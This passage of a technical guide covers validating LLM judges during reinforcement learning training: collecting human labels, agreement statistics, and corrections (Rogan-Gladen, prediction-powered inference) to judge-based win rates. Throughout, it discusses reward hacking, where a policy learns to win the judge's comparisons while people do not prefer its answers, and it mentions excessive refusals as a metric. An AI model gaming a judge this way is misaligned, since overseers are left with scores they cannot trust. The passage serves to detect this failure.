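| Exploitation rate | Weight of incorrect new credits / weight of all new credits | Shows what the policy is now learning to earn | Can rise because genuine gains have run out |
| Newly rewarded failure rate | Losses by the evaluation judge / wins by the training judge, among those wins | Finds reward gains that made answers worse | Errors that both judges share |
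| KL divergence | Mean of ρ − log ρ − 1, per token and per answer | Puts runs on a common scale of drift | Doesn't measure quality |
| Self-internalization gap | Log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it | Shows when learning from the rubric stalls | Flaws in the rubric |
| Length | Median tokens, and ratio to the reference responses | Finds padding or shrinking answers | Some answers need to be longer |
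| Truncation | Answers that hit the token limit / all answers | Finds unfinished answers | Padding that stays under the limit |
| Refusals | Refusals / answers, for harmless and harmful prompts | Finds excessive caution or lost safeguards | Evasive answers without a standard phrase |
| Diversity | Entropy; different four-word sequences / all such sequences | Finds templates | Some tasks call for uniform answers |
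| Ties and reversals | Each count / valid prompts | Helps explain movement toward 50% | A stable rate can cover different prompts |
| Invalid verdicts | Missing or unreadable verdicts / all requested | Shows when the win rate rests on too few prompts | Valid verdicts can still be wrong |

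## Measuring the judge's agreement with people

Every quality score in the log comes from a model, so a team needs human labels on the current checkpoint's answers to check whether the evaluation judge still chooses the answers that people would choose. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o-mini's low error rate on the starting policy's answers poorly predicted its errors during training.

### Collecting the labels

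At each checkpoint it decides to label, the team should:

1. Draw 200 held-out prompts at random, and pair the checkpoint's saved answer to each with the reference response.
2. Hide the step number, the models' names, and both judges' verdicts and explanations.
3. Put the two answers in random order, separately for each rater, and shuffle the pairs.
4. Ask raters the same question as the judge, with the same criteria.
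5. Have two raters work independently on at least 100 of the pairs. One rater is enough for the rest.
6. Save these first verdicts, then settle differences by a rule written before the run.

A rater who meets the same prompt at a later checkpoint may recognize the reference response, so repeated prompts should go to someone else.

Raters who see the judge's verdict tend to accept it. The annotator in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) did not see the judge's label, its reasoning or the name of the model under test. To save effort, *RobustMAD* (2026) showed experts the judge's score and explanation and asked whether they agreed. They did in 93.8% of cases, but this measures how often experts accept a score after reading the argument for it. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used both methods. Annotators rated 96% of the automated grading acceptable or mainly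 acceptable, but when they scored answers themselves, only 40% of their scores were within ten percentage points of the automated ones.

*Tiny Moves* (2026) gave raters the judge's exact prompt, which rules out different instructions as the cause of a disagreement. But if the prompt leaves out something people care about, raters who follow it closely will miss the same thing. A free comment box helps to catch such omissions.

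A single rater may be unusually strict or lenient. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators labeled the same 49 claims, agreed on 87.8%, and then worked separately. The judges agreed less with one annotator, partly because that annotator accepted borderline claims that one of the judges rejected.

*Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (Knight, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) gives a good example of how to settle disputes. Two people graded 125 answers independently and then, without seeing the automated grades, discussed the 22 on which they differed. Five of their disagreements with the automated grader came from one question. The answering model had said it found nothing relevant, then offered general advice that happened to contain the correct answer. The grader read the rubric literally and accepted this, but the people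 didn't. Once such cases appear, a written rule should cover them.

The rule for comparing a judge with several human raters can change the measured agreement a great deal. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority only 51% of the time. The rule should also specify when to exclude a rater. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) left out one of six annotators for agreeing less with the others, which is defensible but necessarily raises agreement among the remaining annotators.

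Long answers are expensive to label. *GDPval* (2025) compares AI systems' work with that of professionals, and an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess one piece of work, at a cost of $86. At that price, 200 assessments cost about $17,000, so a team may be able to label answers from only a few checkpoints.

### A worked example

Suppose a team labels 200 pairs at step 100 and another 200 at step 500. All the numbers are invented, and there are no ties.

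Step 100:

| | People prefer new | People prefer reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers new | 92 | 24 | 116 |
| Judge prefers reference | 20 | 64 | 84 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

Step 500:

| | People prefer new | People prefer reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers new | 92 | 56 | 148 |
| Judge prefers reference | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| Total | 104 | 96 | 200 |

Let a be the number of pairs where both prefer the new answer, b where only the judge does, c where only people do, and d where both prefer the reference response. With n pairs in total,

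raw agreement = (a + d)/n

sensitivity = a/(a + c)

specificity = d/(b + d).

Sensitivity is the share of people's choices of the new answer that the judge matches. Specificity is the same share for the reference response.

Cohen's kappa adjusts raw agreement for the matches that chance would produce. If the judge's win rate is J and the human win rate is H, two raters choosing independently at those rates would agree on a share

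chance = J · H + (1 − J)(1 − H),

and kappa = (raw agreement − chance)/(1 − chance). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| | Step 100 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's win rate | 58% | 74% |
| Human win rate | 56% | 52% |
| Raw agreement | 78% | 66% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 88% |
| Specificity | 73% | 42% |

The judge's win rate has risen by 16 points, but people's verdicts don't support any of that gain. The human win rates, each with an interval of about ±7 points, are also too imprecise to show that quality has fallen. The team also has to test whether chance could explain the drop in agreement.

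The judge's specificity fell during training. When people preferred the reference response, the judge chose the new answer 27% of the time at step 100 and 58% at step 500. Sensitivity rose over the same period, so a team that logged only sensitivity would think the judge had improved.

These two rates determine the judge's win rate:

J = sensitivity · H + (1 − specificity)(1 − H).

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, use this relation to show how a judge distorts comparisons. If sensitivity and specificity stay constant, any true change in H reaches the judge's win rate multiplied by

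Youden's J statistic = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

At step 100 this is 0.55, so a four-point fall in the human win rate should have lowered the judge's win rate by about two points, to 56%. It rose to 74% instead because the judge's error rates had changed. Validating a judge only once, before a run, doesn't detect such changes, so its later win rates can be misleading.

The 56 pairs where only the judge preferred the new answer are worth reading. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that a team can use to look for patterns across all the labels. The method models the judge's underlying score as a multiple of the human score plus a weighted sum of features such as length or formatting. A clearly positive weight on length means the judge rewards length more than people do.

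### When each statistic misleads

Raw agreement looks high when one verdict dominates. If people prefer the new answer on 90% of pairs late in a successful run, a judge that always picks the new answer agrees with them 90% of the time. Collot and colleagues consider raw accuracy suitable for pairwise comparisons because their labels are naturally balanced, which is true when the labels are "first answer" and "second answer" in random order. But a harness compares new answers with reference responses, and the balance between those two verdicts shifts as the policy improves.

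In their example from safety ratings, the choice of statistic determines which of two judges scores higher. Of 1,000 answers, 8.3% were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable answers, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher raw accuracy (90% to 85%) despite missing more violations, but the first had higher balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity (81% to 75%).

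Kappa has the opposite problem with lopsided labels, and can be near zero even when annotators almost always agree. On one question in *PairPref* (2026), annotators agreed on 97.75% of items, but kappa was −0.010 because nearly every item belonged to one category and chance agreement was 97.77%. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) avoids kappa for such data and reports alternatives such as PABAK, which for two categories is twice the raw agreement minus one. PABAK is higher than kappa here, but it only rescales raw agreement. When the rare category has so few items, the remedy is to label more of them. In the worked example, chance agreement is 51% at both steps, so a change in balance can't explain the fall in kappa.

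Kappa values have conventional names. The scale in *LAMUS* (2026) calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", and the values at steps 100 and 500 would fall in these ranges. These names don't show whether a judge is good enough for a particular decision.

Sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on how often the new answer wins, but each uses only part of the sample. If people prefer the new answer on 180 of 200 pairs, specificity is calculated from the other 20, and a value of 70% has a confidence interval of roughly ±20 points. Both measures can also change if the pairs become harder.

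Rank correlation suits judges that give graded scores. Spearman's version replaces the scores with their ranks and calculates an ordinary correlation. It ignores a constant shift, so a judge that scores everything two points higher than people do still gets a perfect 1. The correlation drops when the human scores hardly vary. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judges on whether two database records describe the same thing. The correlation was 0.78 to 0.87 for records that didn't match and 0.23 to 0.41 for those that did. People had scored all the matching records high, so there was almost no order for the judge to reproduce.

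Ties affect every one of these statistics. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the disagreements between annotators were between a tie and a definite choice. The automated judge in *ReFigBench* (2026) matched 72.4% of people's definite preferences, but agreement fell to between 51% and 53% when ties counted as a third category. *GDPval* scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and calculates

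agreement = average of 1 − |human score − judge score|,

so a tie against a win counts as half an agreement. This matches the half-point for ties in the win rate, but a judge that always declares a tie would score at least 50%. A harness should report this figure along with the agreement on pairs where both sides made a choice, and state how many pairs that leaves out.

Agreement, like the win rate, should be reported by stratum or criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found a kappa of 0.74 between a panel of models and the human consensus, but kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

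### Random and targeted samples

A random sample estimates agreement on the whole held-out set without adjustment, but many of the labels go to easy pairs. A team can learn more about the judges' errors by oversampling pairs on which the training judge and the evaluation judge disagree, but this makes the evaluation judge look worse than it is unless the team adjusts the results.

Knight and colleagues gave graders a packet that mixed a random sample of 100 answers with cases chosen because they were unresolved or could affect the system's settings. The graders didn't know which were which. The automated grades matched people's settled verdicts 92.9% of the time on the random sample (kappa 0.81) and 88.3% of the time on the whole packet (kappa 0.71).

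As with oversampled strata, reweighting corrects the average. Each label gets the weight

weight = pairs in its group / labeled pairs in its group.

Suppose the judges agree on 700 of 1,000 pairs and disagree on 300, and the team labels 100 from each group. The evaluation judge matches people on 90% of the first 100 and 55% of the others. The simple average is 72.5%. With weights of 7 and 3, the estimate for all 1,000 pairs is

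(7 × 90 + 3 × 55)/1,000 = 79.5%.

The interval is about ±5 points, compared with ±5.6 for a random sample of 200, so targeting disagreements barely improves the overall estimate. Taking 180 of the 200 labels from the disagreements would widen the interval to about ±9.5 points. Targeting helps more when estimating agreement within the disagreements themselves, where 100 labels give an interval of ±10 points. A random sample would include only about 60 such labels, which give ±13.

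Sampling by the judge's verdict can distort the other statistics even more. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) sampled equal numbers of facts that a judge had marked as supported and unsupported, because the judge had marked about 79% as supported. The paper notes that the results don't estimate agreement on the full test set. In the worked example, doing this at step 500 would mean labeling 100 pairs where the judge preferred the new answer and 100 where it preferred the reference response. At the same error rates, the four counts would be about 62, 38, 23 and 77. Sensitivity would appear to be 73% and specificity 67%, hiding the fall in specificity to 42%. Multiplying the first two counts by 1.48 and the last two by 0.52 restores the original table.

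Weighting cannot correct for a group that the sample leaves out. For example, a sample made up only of items on which the two judges disagree would miss every error they share. In a related case, *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used one model's disagreements with existing labels to choose items for relabeling and later evaluated the same model on the result, so it warns that the model's scores reflect the sampling. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) cites more formal methods, which use a prediction model to decide which items people should label within a fixed budget.

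For most teams, a random sample of 200 pairs should be the main measurement, with a separate batch of disputed pairs if the budget allows. Shuffling the two together keeps raters from treating the disputed pairs differently.

### Human-human agreement as the yardstick

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so a judge's agreement with one person is hard to interpret until the team knows how often two people agree. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the judge agreed with an expert (kappa 0.52) almost as much as two experts agreed with each other on a subset of the same answers (kappa 0.54).

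Recent figures for agreement between judges and people vary widely between tasks. *MKA* (2026) graded professional work against pass-or-fail criteria, *BLUEX v2* (2026) graded answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) looked for violations of a rubric on undesirable AI behavior. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) had judges and people rank four responses written for a described person.

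| Study | Verdict | Judge and human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Criterion passed or failed | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Knight and colleagues, random sample | Answer correct or incorrect | 90.6–92.9% | 92.7% |
| *BLUEX v2* | Criterion met or not | 87.0–89.5% | 94.5% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Violation present or not | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *GDPval* | Better of two pieces of work | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *Who Should We Listen to More?* | Order of each pair in a ranking | 53.7–55.6% | 48.4% |

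In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, the median agreement with experts was 83% across 13 studies, and the median kappa was 0.78 across 10.

The 66% agreement at step 500 in the worked example is about the same as *GDPval*'s average, so a fixed minimum such as 75% would be too strict for some tasks and too lenient for others. If two raters agree on 80% of pairs at both steps, the judge has gone from 2 points below them to 14 points below. If the raters' agreement has fallen to 67%, the pairs have probably become harder to judge. *GDPval* found that judge-human and human-human agreement were both lower for stronger models, whose work was harder to tell apart from the professionals'. The team therefore needs to measure human-human agreement on the same pairs at every labeled checkpoint. With 100 shared pairs and 80% agreement, the interval for that measurement is about ±8 points.

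Reporting a judge's agreement with people as a percentage of the agreement between people can make the judge look better than it is. *MKA*'s judge scores 96.4% on this measure, but it disagrees with a human rater on 3.8% of criteria, whereas two human raters disagree on 0.2%.

Judge-human and human-human agreement also have to be measured against the same kind of reference. If raters and a judge each independently make the correct choice 80% of the time, two raters agree on 68% of pairs, and so do the judge and one rater. The majority of three raters is correct about 90% of the time, so the judge agrees with it on 74% of pairs and appears to outperform people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured this effect with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows more than two raters. The models' agreement was 0.08 higher on average when they were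 compared with a majority of three people instead of with individuals. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a reinforcement learning study of dialogue with dementia patients, the judge matched the human majority on 81.3% of 400 pairs, which is also not comparable with agreement between two individuals.

A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, although many papers call human-human agreement a ceiling. In the same imaginary case, a judge that always made the correct choice would agree with each rater 80% of the time, well above the 68% between raters. Very low human agreement is a reason to rewrite the question. At the 48.4% agreement in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, whether a judge agrees with one rater is little evidence of the judge's quality.

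A judge's disagreements with people matter most on pairs where people agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compared judges with a held-out human rater and found that the judges fell clearly short on items with high human consensus, but that the gap shrank toward zero on the most contested ones. An overall average can therefore hide errors on the clearest cases. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* looked only at facts on which both annotators agreed and found that 87% to 94% of the judge's errors were accepting facts that people rejected. One-sided errors like these raise the win rate, while errors in both directions partly cancel out.

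Netflix turns human agreement into a rule for its judges of recommendation texts. As Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, at least three people label each of about 300 texts a week. On each metric, including sensitivity and specificity, the judge must satisfy

judge's score ≥ mean of the raters' scores − 2 standard deviations,

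where all the scores measure agreement with the majority label. The minimum falls when people find a week's texts hard, which is sensible, but it also falls when one rater is careless. Raters' scores of 95%, 90% and 88% set a minimum of 84%, while 95%, 90% and 75% set it at 66%. Each rater's own vote also counts toward the majority, which favors the raters over the judge. Comparing both the judge and one rater with the remaining raters avoids that problem.

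### Labels that tuned the judge

If a team rewrites its judge's instructions until the judge agrees with a set of human labels, it can't use those labels to show that the judge is accurate. Part of the improvement comes from fitting those particular pairs, and picking the best of many versions inflates the score, as it does with checkpoints. Using those labels to tune a score threshold or choose examples for the prompt also inflates the score.

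Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a large drop in agreement for a code-quality judge. After its instructions were tuned on 15 code directories, the judge exactly matched the human scores on 80% of them. With the same instructions, it matched only 51.9% of the reference scores on the full set of 54. The full set includes the 15 used for tuning, so if those 12 matches held, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

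However, people scored only the 15 tuning directories. A model tuned to approximate their scores supplied the other 39 labels, so some of the apparent drop may come from that model's errors. The 80% is also imprecise, with an interval from about 55% to 93%. The 51.9% was the best of six results on the full set, so it is slightly optimistic too. The experiment gives good reason to distrust the 80%, but it doesn't measure how well the judge agrees with people on new code.

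The remedy is to divide the human labels before tuning begins and reserve one part, like the sealed prompts, for a single test of the finished judge. The judge stays frozen during a run, so people can use each checkpoint's new labels to validate it. After the run, they can use those labels to tune the judge for the next one. Kong and colleagues do this with weekly samples, checking the judge against each sample and also adding it to the data for future tuning.

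## Correcting judge scores with a small set of human labels

The human labels used to measure a judge's errors can also correct the win rate computed from its verdicts. If a team has both human and judge verdicts on perhaps 200 pairs, and only judge verdicts on the rest of the held-out set, it can estimate the judge's errors from the first group and adjust the score on the second. This works with labels for the current checkpoint's responses, but labels for an earlier checkpoint's can make the score less accurate than no correction.

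### Why a judge with high agreement is still biased

Let θ be the win rate people would give if they labeled every held-out prompt, p the judge's win rate, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The earlier formula for the judge's win rate then becomes

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity agrees with people on 90% of pairs. But if people prefer the new answer in 80% of pairs, the judge picks it in only 74%, because it wrongly rejects the new answer in 8% of all pairs and wrongly picks it in only 2%.

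The two kinds of error cancel at only one true win rate, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give as (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁) in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The judge overstates win rates below this point and understates those above it. In the worked example with 200 labeled pairs per checkpoint, the point was 60% at step 100. The win rate from human labels was 56%, so the judge's 58% was nearly right, partly by luck. By step 500 the point had moved to 83%, and the judge's 74% was 22 points too high.

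If a judge's scores are biased, scoring more prompts narrows the confidence interval around their average but doesn't remove the bias. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared a cheap judge's scores with those of GPT-5, which stood in for human raters, on up to 5,000 prompts. The ordinary 95% intervals around the cheap judge's average missed the true value in all 50 repetitions.

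The same bias makes significance tests unreliable. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality, using judges with biases such as a preference for longer answers. A test at the 5% significance level should report a difference in 5% of such comparisons. With yes-or-no verdicts and a kappa of 0.81, it reported one in about 37%. With ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures, and it returned to the expected level only when agreement was above 0.99.

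Better agreement can bring more false positives. A judge with little random error and a small, consistent bias toward one system will agree closely with people, and the lack of random error makes the bias easier to mistake for a real difference. The false positive rates depend on the biases Arawjo built into the simulations, so they don't predict the error rate of a particular judge, but they do show that no agreement score makes a test on raw verdicts safe.

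### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation above for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the win rate the judge would produce if people never preferred the new answer. The denominator is Youden's J statistic, and dividing by it restores the real differences that the judge's errors shrink. At step 100, the correction gives (0.58 + 0.727 − 1)/0.549 = 56%, which matches the human labels.

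The corrected win rate is uncertain for two reasons. The judge has scored a limited number of prompts, and the team has estimated q₀ and q₁ from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues include both in the variance:

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Here n is the number of prompts with only a judge verdict, m₁ the number of labeled pairs where people prefer the new answer, and m₀ the number where they prefer the reference response. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate each error rate, and shift the interval's center slightly. In simulations with 1,000 judged prompts and 200 labels, these intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals around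 the raw score almost never contained it, except near the win rate where the judge's errors cancel.

Suppose the judge has scored 800 further prompts at step 100, with the same win rate of 58%. The corrected estimate is 56% ± 12 points. Unlimited judge verdicts would narrow the margin only to ±10 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. Those labels alone give 56% ± 7 points, so the team would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

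The correction gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, Lee and colleagues' condition requires both to be at least 85%, even with unlimited judge verdicts and a true win rate of 50%. At 90%, the correction is more precise for true win rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

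### What happens when the labels are old

The main advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that the team can reuse its labels when the win rate changes. Suppose people's win rate rises from 56% to 66% after step 100, while the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge will report 63.5%, and the correction with the step-100 labels will return 66%. Subtracting the two points by which the judge overstated the win rate at step 100 would give 61.5%.

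Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this advantage, although they favor another method. They varied the share of wins among the labeled pairs from 30% to 70% while keeping it at 51% in the test data. Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. Their own method, which learns how the judge's continuous score relates to the human verdict, was off by 14 points at both 30% and 70%. When the labeled pairs and the test data had the same share of wins, their method was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.9 points against 3.2 for Rogan-Gladen.

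Rogan-Gladen doesn't tolerate a change in the judge's error rates, and training can cause one. With the error rates from step 100 and the judge's win rate from step 500, the correction gives

(0.74 + 0.727 − 1)/0.549 = 85%.

The correction raises the judge's apparent gain since step 100 from 16 points to 29, but human labels give a win rate of only 52% at step 500. The interval around the corrected value, about 73% to 98%, excludes 52% because it accounts for chance errors in q₀ and q₁ but not for changes in their true values. With error rates measured afresh at step 500, the same correction formula gives (0.74 + 0.417 − 1)/0.301 = 52%.

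Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of the error:

bias = [θ · (change in q₁) − (1 − θ) · (change in q₀)] / old Youden's J.

In the example, the 31-point fall in specificity accounts for 27 of the 33 points of bias, and the six-point rise in sensitivity accounts for the rest. A policy that learns to score well with its judge will tend to win more of the judge's comparisons whether or not people prefer its answers, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Both changes push the corrected win rate up. Their effects would partly cancel if the two rates rose or fell together.

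Fiedler also found such errors with real models. Two judges graded the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Fiedler estimated the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. But it appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, and 33 points less accurate after the correction, with an interval that excluded zero. This judge had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

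Checking for a significant change in Youden's J isn't a sufficient safeguard. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J between Gemma and Qwen included zero for both judges. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, although the two models were almost exactly equal. Two checkpoints of one policy are probably more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but training may change the features of the answers that cause the judge's errors.

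Keeping the prompts fixed doesn't prevent the problem either. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated their judge on one model's answers, then applied the calibration to four other setups that answered the same prompts. It held for three. For the fourth, a model instructed to be unhelpful, it overestimated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend collecting 50 to 200 fresh labels for each new policy and testing whether the average difference between the labels and the calibrated scores is zero. At step 500, 50 fresh labels would give a win rate of about 52% ± 14 points, enough to reject the 85%.

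### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It starts with the judge's win rate on the unlabeled prompts and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the labeled ones:

PPI estimate = judge's win rate + average of (human verdict − judge verdict).

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. At step 500, the human score minus the judge's score is +1 on the 12 pairs where only people preferred the new answer, −1 on the 56 pairs where only the judge did, and 0 on the other 132. The average difference is −44/200, or −22 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's win rate of 74% gives a corrected rate of 52%. Ties can count as 0.5 without changing the method, whereas Rogan-Gladen would need a larger table of error rates to handle them.

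The variance again has two parts:

Var = p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the differences)/m,

where m is the number of labeled pairs. If the judge has scored so many prompts that the first part is negligible, the standard error at step 500 is √(0.2916/200) = 0.038. The human labels alone have a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48/200) = 0.035. Adding unlimited judge verdicts therefore makes the estimate less precise. With 800 unlabeled prompts, the standard error rises to 0.041.

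*No Free Lunch* (2025) explains that PPI depends on the variance of the difference between the label and the prediction, which can exceed the variance of the label if the two are poorly correlated. For win rates near 50%, the labels have a variance of about 0.25. The variance of the differences is the share of pairs on which people and the judge disagree, minus the square of the average difference. A judge with no average bias must therefore disagree with people on fewer than about 25% of pairs to help. At step 100 the disagreement was 22%, so the gain was small even with unlimited prompts.

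Power tuning, the method in *PPI++* (2023), reduces the weight of a poor judge. It starts from the human win rate and uses the judge only to adjust for differences between the labeled and unlabeled prompts:

estimate = human win rate + λ · (judge's win rate on unlabeled prompts − judge's win rate on labeled prompts).

With λ = 0, this is the human estimate, and with λ = 1, it is ordinary PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the value that minimizes the variance:

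λ = [n/(n + m)] · covariance of human and judge verdicts / variance of judge verdicts.

With 200 labels and 800 other prompts, λ is 0.44 at step 100 and 0.31 at step 500. Suppose the judge's win rate on the 800 prompts at step 500 is 76% instead of 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The Rogan-Gladen estimate then rises from 52% to 59%, because the method divides the change by 0.3. The ordinary PPI estimate rises from 52% to 54%, and the power-tuned PPI estimate rises only to 52.6%.

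The table compares the methods when the judge's win rate is the same on labeled and unlabeled prompts:

| Estimate of people's win rate | Step 100 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 56% ± 6.9 | 52% ± 6.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, fresh labels | 56% ± 12.1 | 52% ± 21.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from step 100 | 56% ± 12.1 | 85% ± 12.6 |
| Ordinary PPI, fresh labels | 56% ± 7.3 | 52% ± 8.1 |
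| Power-tuned PPI, fresh labels | 56% ± 6.0 | 52% ± 6.6 |

Two proofs by Chen and colleagues explain the ranking of the three corrections. The first shows that, with fresh random labels and large samples, Rogan-Gladen is always less precise than ordinary PPI unless the judge is perfect. The second shows that no well-behaved method can beat power-tuned PPI for yes-or-no verdicts when the only information is the judge's verdict and the labels.

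In a test on human votes from Chatbot Arena, Chen and colleagues labeled 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons. The average 90% interval was 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with ordinary PPI, and 27 to 30 with power tuning and two closely related methods. They didn't report an interval for the labels alone, but the standard formula gives a width of about 24 to 26 points for samples of that size. The judges, some of them barely better than chance, therefore seem to have added nothing.

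Power tuning does not work with human labels collected on an earlier checkpoint. Fiedler shows that if the labels come from another model's outputs, the estimate is unbiased only when λ equals 1 divided by Youden's J, which turns the formula into the Rogan-Gladen estimator. A team that wants the stability of power tuning therefore has to label outputs from the current checkpoint.

### How many labels, and how good a judge

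Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system in a comparison, and the evalstats package reports no PPI results with fewer than 15. These minimums keep the method valid but are too small for tracking checkpoints. Thirty labels without judge scores give an interval of about ±18 points, and even a good judge won't narrow it enough.

Whether a judge is worth using depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and people's. With power tuning, the labels are worth as much as

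effective labels = m / (1 − ρ² · (1 − m/N))

human labels without a judge, where N is the total number of prompts. Arawjo's threshold for a useful judge is ρ² ≥ 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 and makes each label worth roughly 1.5. Below 0.2, or a kappa of about 0.43, the gain is too small to justify a judge.

In the worked example, the 200 labels are worth 264 at step 100, where ρ² is 0.30, and 221 at step 500, where ρ² is 0.12. The harness has already collected the judge's verdicts, so in theory even a small gain requires nothing extra. But the team also has to estimate λ from the labels, and the guarantee that tuning does no harm applies to large samples. Arawjo's package pulls λ toward a more stable value when there are few labels.

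In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) offer another way to handle small samples. They estimate the win rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range that is plausible given the labels. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence.

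The labels have to meet several conditions:

- The team must choose the labeled prompts at random, or reweight any groups that it oversampled. Choosing new prompts in response to earlier labels invalidates the usual intervals. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, provide intervals for that case.
- To compare two checkpoints, people should label both checkpoints' answers to the same prompts, so that the correction can use paired differences.
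- Perfect agreement in a small sample needs caution, because PPI then treats the judge as flawless. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labeled pairs per system, one with an error in each direction.

Errors in the human labels also carry over into the correction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the measured sensitivity describes agreement with the annotator, which may differ from accuracy. Suppose a judge and an annotator each classify correct and incorrect answers with 90% accuracy, their errors are independent, and half the answers are correct. The judge's sensitivity will appear to be 82% instead of 90%. Label errors matter most for factual questions, because for preferences the target is usually what people choose, and a rater's verdict is a sample of that.

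In one of Arawjo's examples, 15 human labels per style reversed a judge's ranking of two styles of writing feedback. The judge scored 60 simulated pieces of feedback, and its scores had an agreement of 0.83 with human ratings. The raw scores put the plainer style 0.08 points behind on a 25-point scale. The corrected estimate put it 1.43 points ahead (interval 0.53 to 2.32), close to the true gain of 1.5 in the simulation. The judge had favored longer feedback, and the correction worked without anyone identifying that bias.

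### Which estimate to report

The choice depends mainly on whether the team has labels from the current checkpoint:

| Available labels | Estimate to report |
|---|---|
| At least 30 fresh random labels, ρ² of 0.4 or more | Power-tuned PPI |
| At least 30 fresh random labels, ρ² between 0.2 and 0.4 | Power-tuned PPI, with the human-only estimate beside it |
| Fresh random labels, but fewer than 30 or ρ² below 0.2 | Human labels alone |
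| Old labels only, and earlier checks found stable error rates | Rogan-Gladen, as a provisional figure |
| Old labels only, and no evidence of stable error rates | The raw judge win rate, marked as uncorrected |

Rogan-Gladen is most defensible for checkpoints that fall between two labeled ones where the judge had similar error rates, and when the judge's Youden's J is well above 0.5. The team shouldn't use it to decide which checkpoint to release, because 50 fresh labels would be a better basis for that decision than any number of old ones. The team should also choose the correction rule before the run, because the estimates can differ by 30 points and it would be easy to pick the most favorable one afterward.

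## Detecting rising scores with falling agreement

Between steps 100 and 500 of the worked example, the evaluation judge's win rate rose by 16 points while its agreement with people fell by 12. An alarm is a rule for deciding when such a pattern is strong enough to act on. The team should write the rule before the run, because afterward it is easy to find a threshold or a baseline that makes the result look harmless. The basic alarm fires at a labeled checkpoint if all of these conditions hold:

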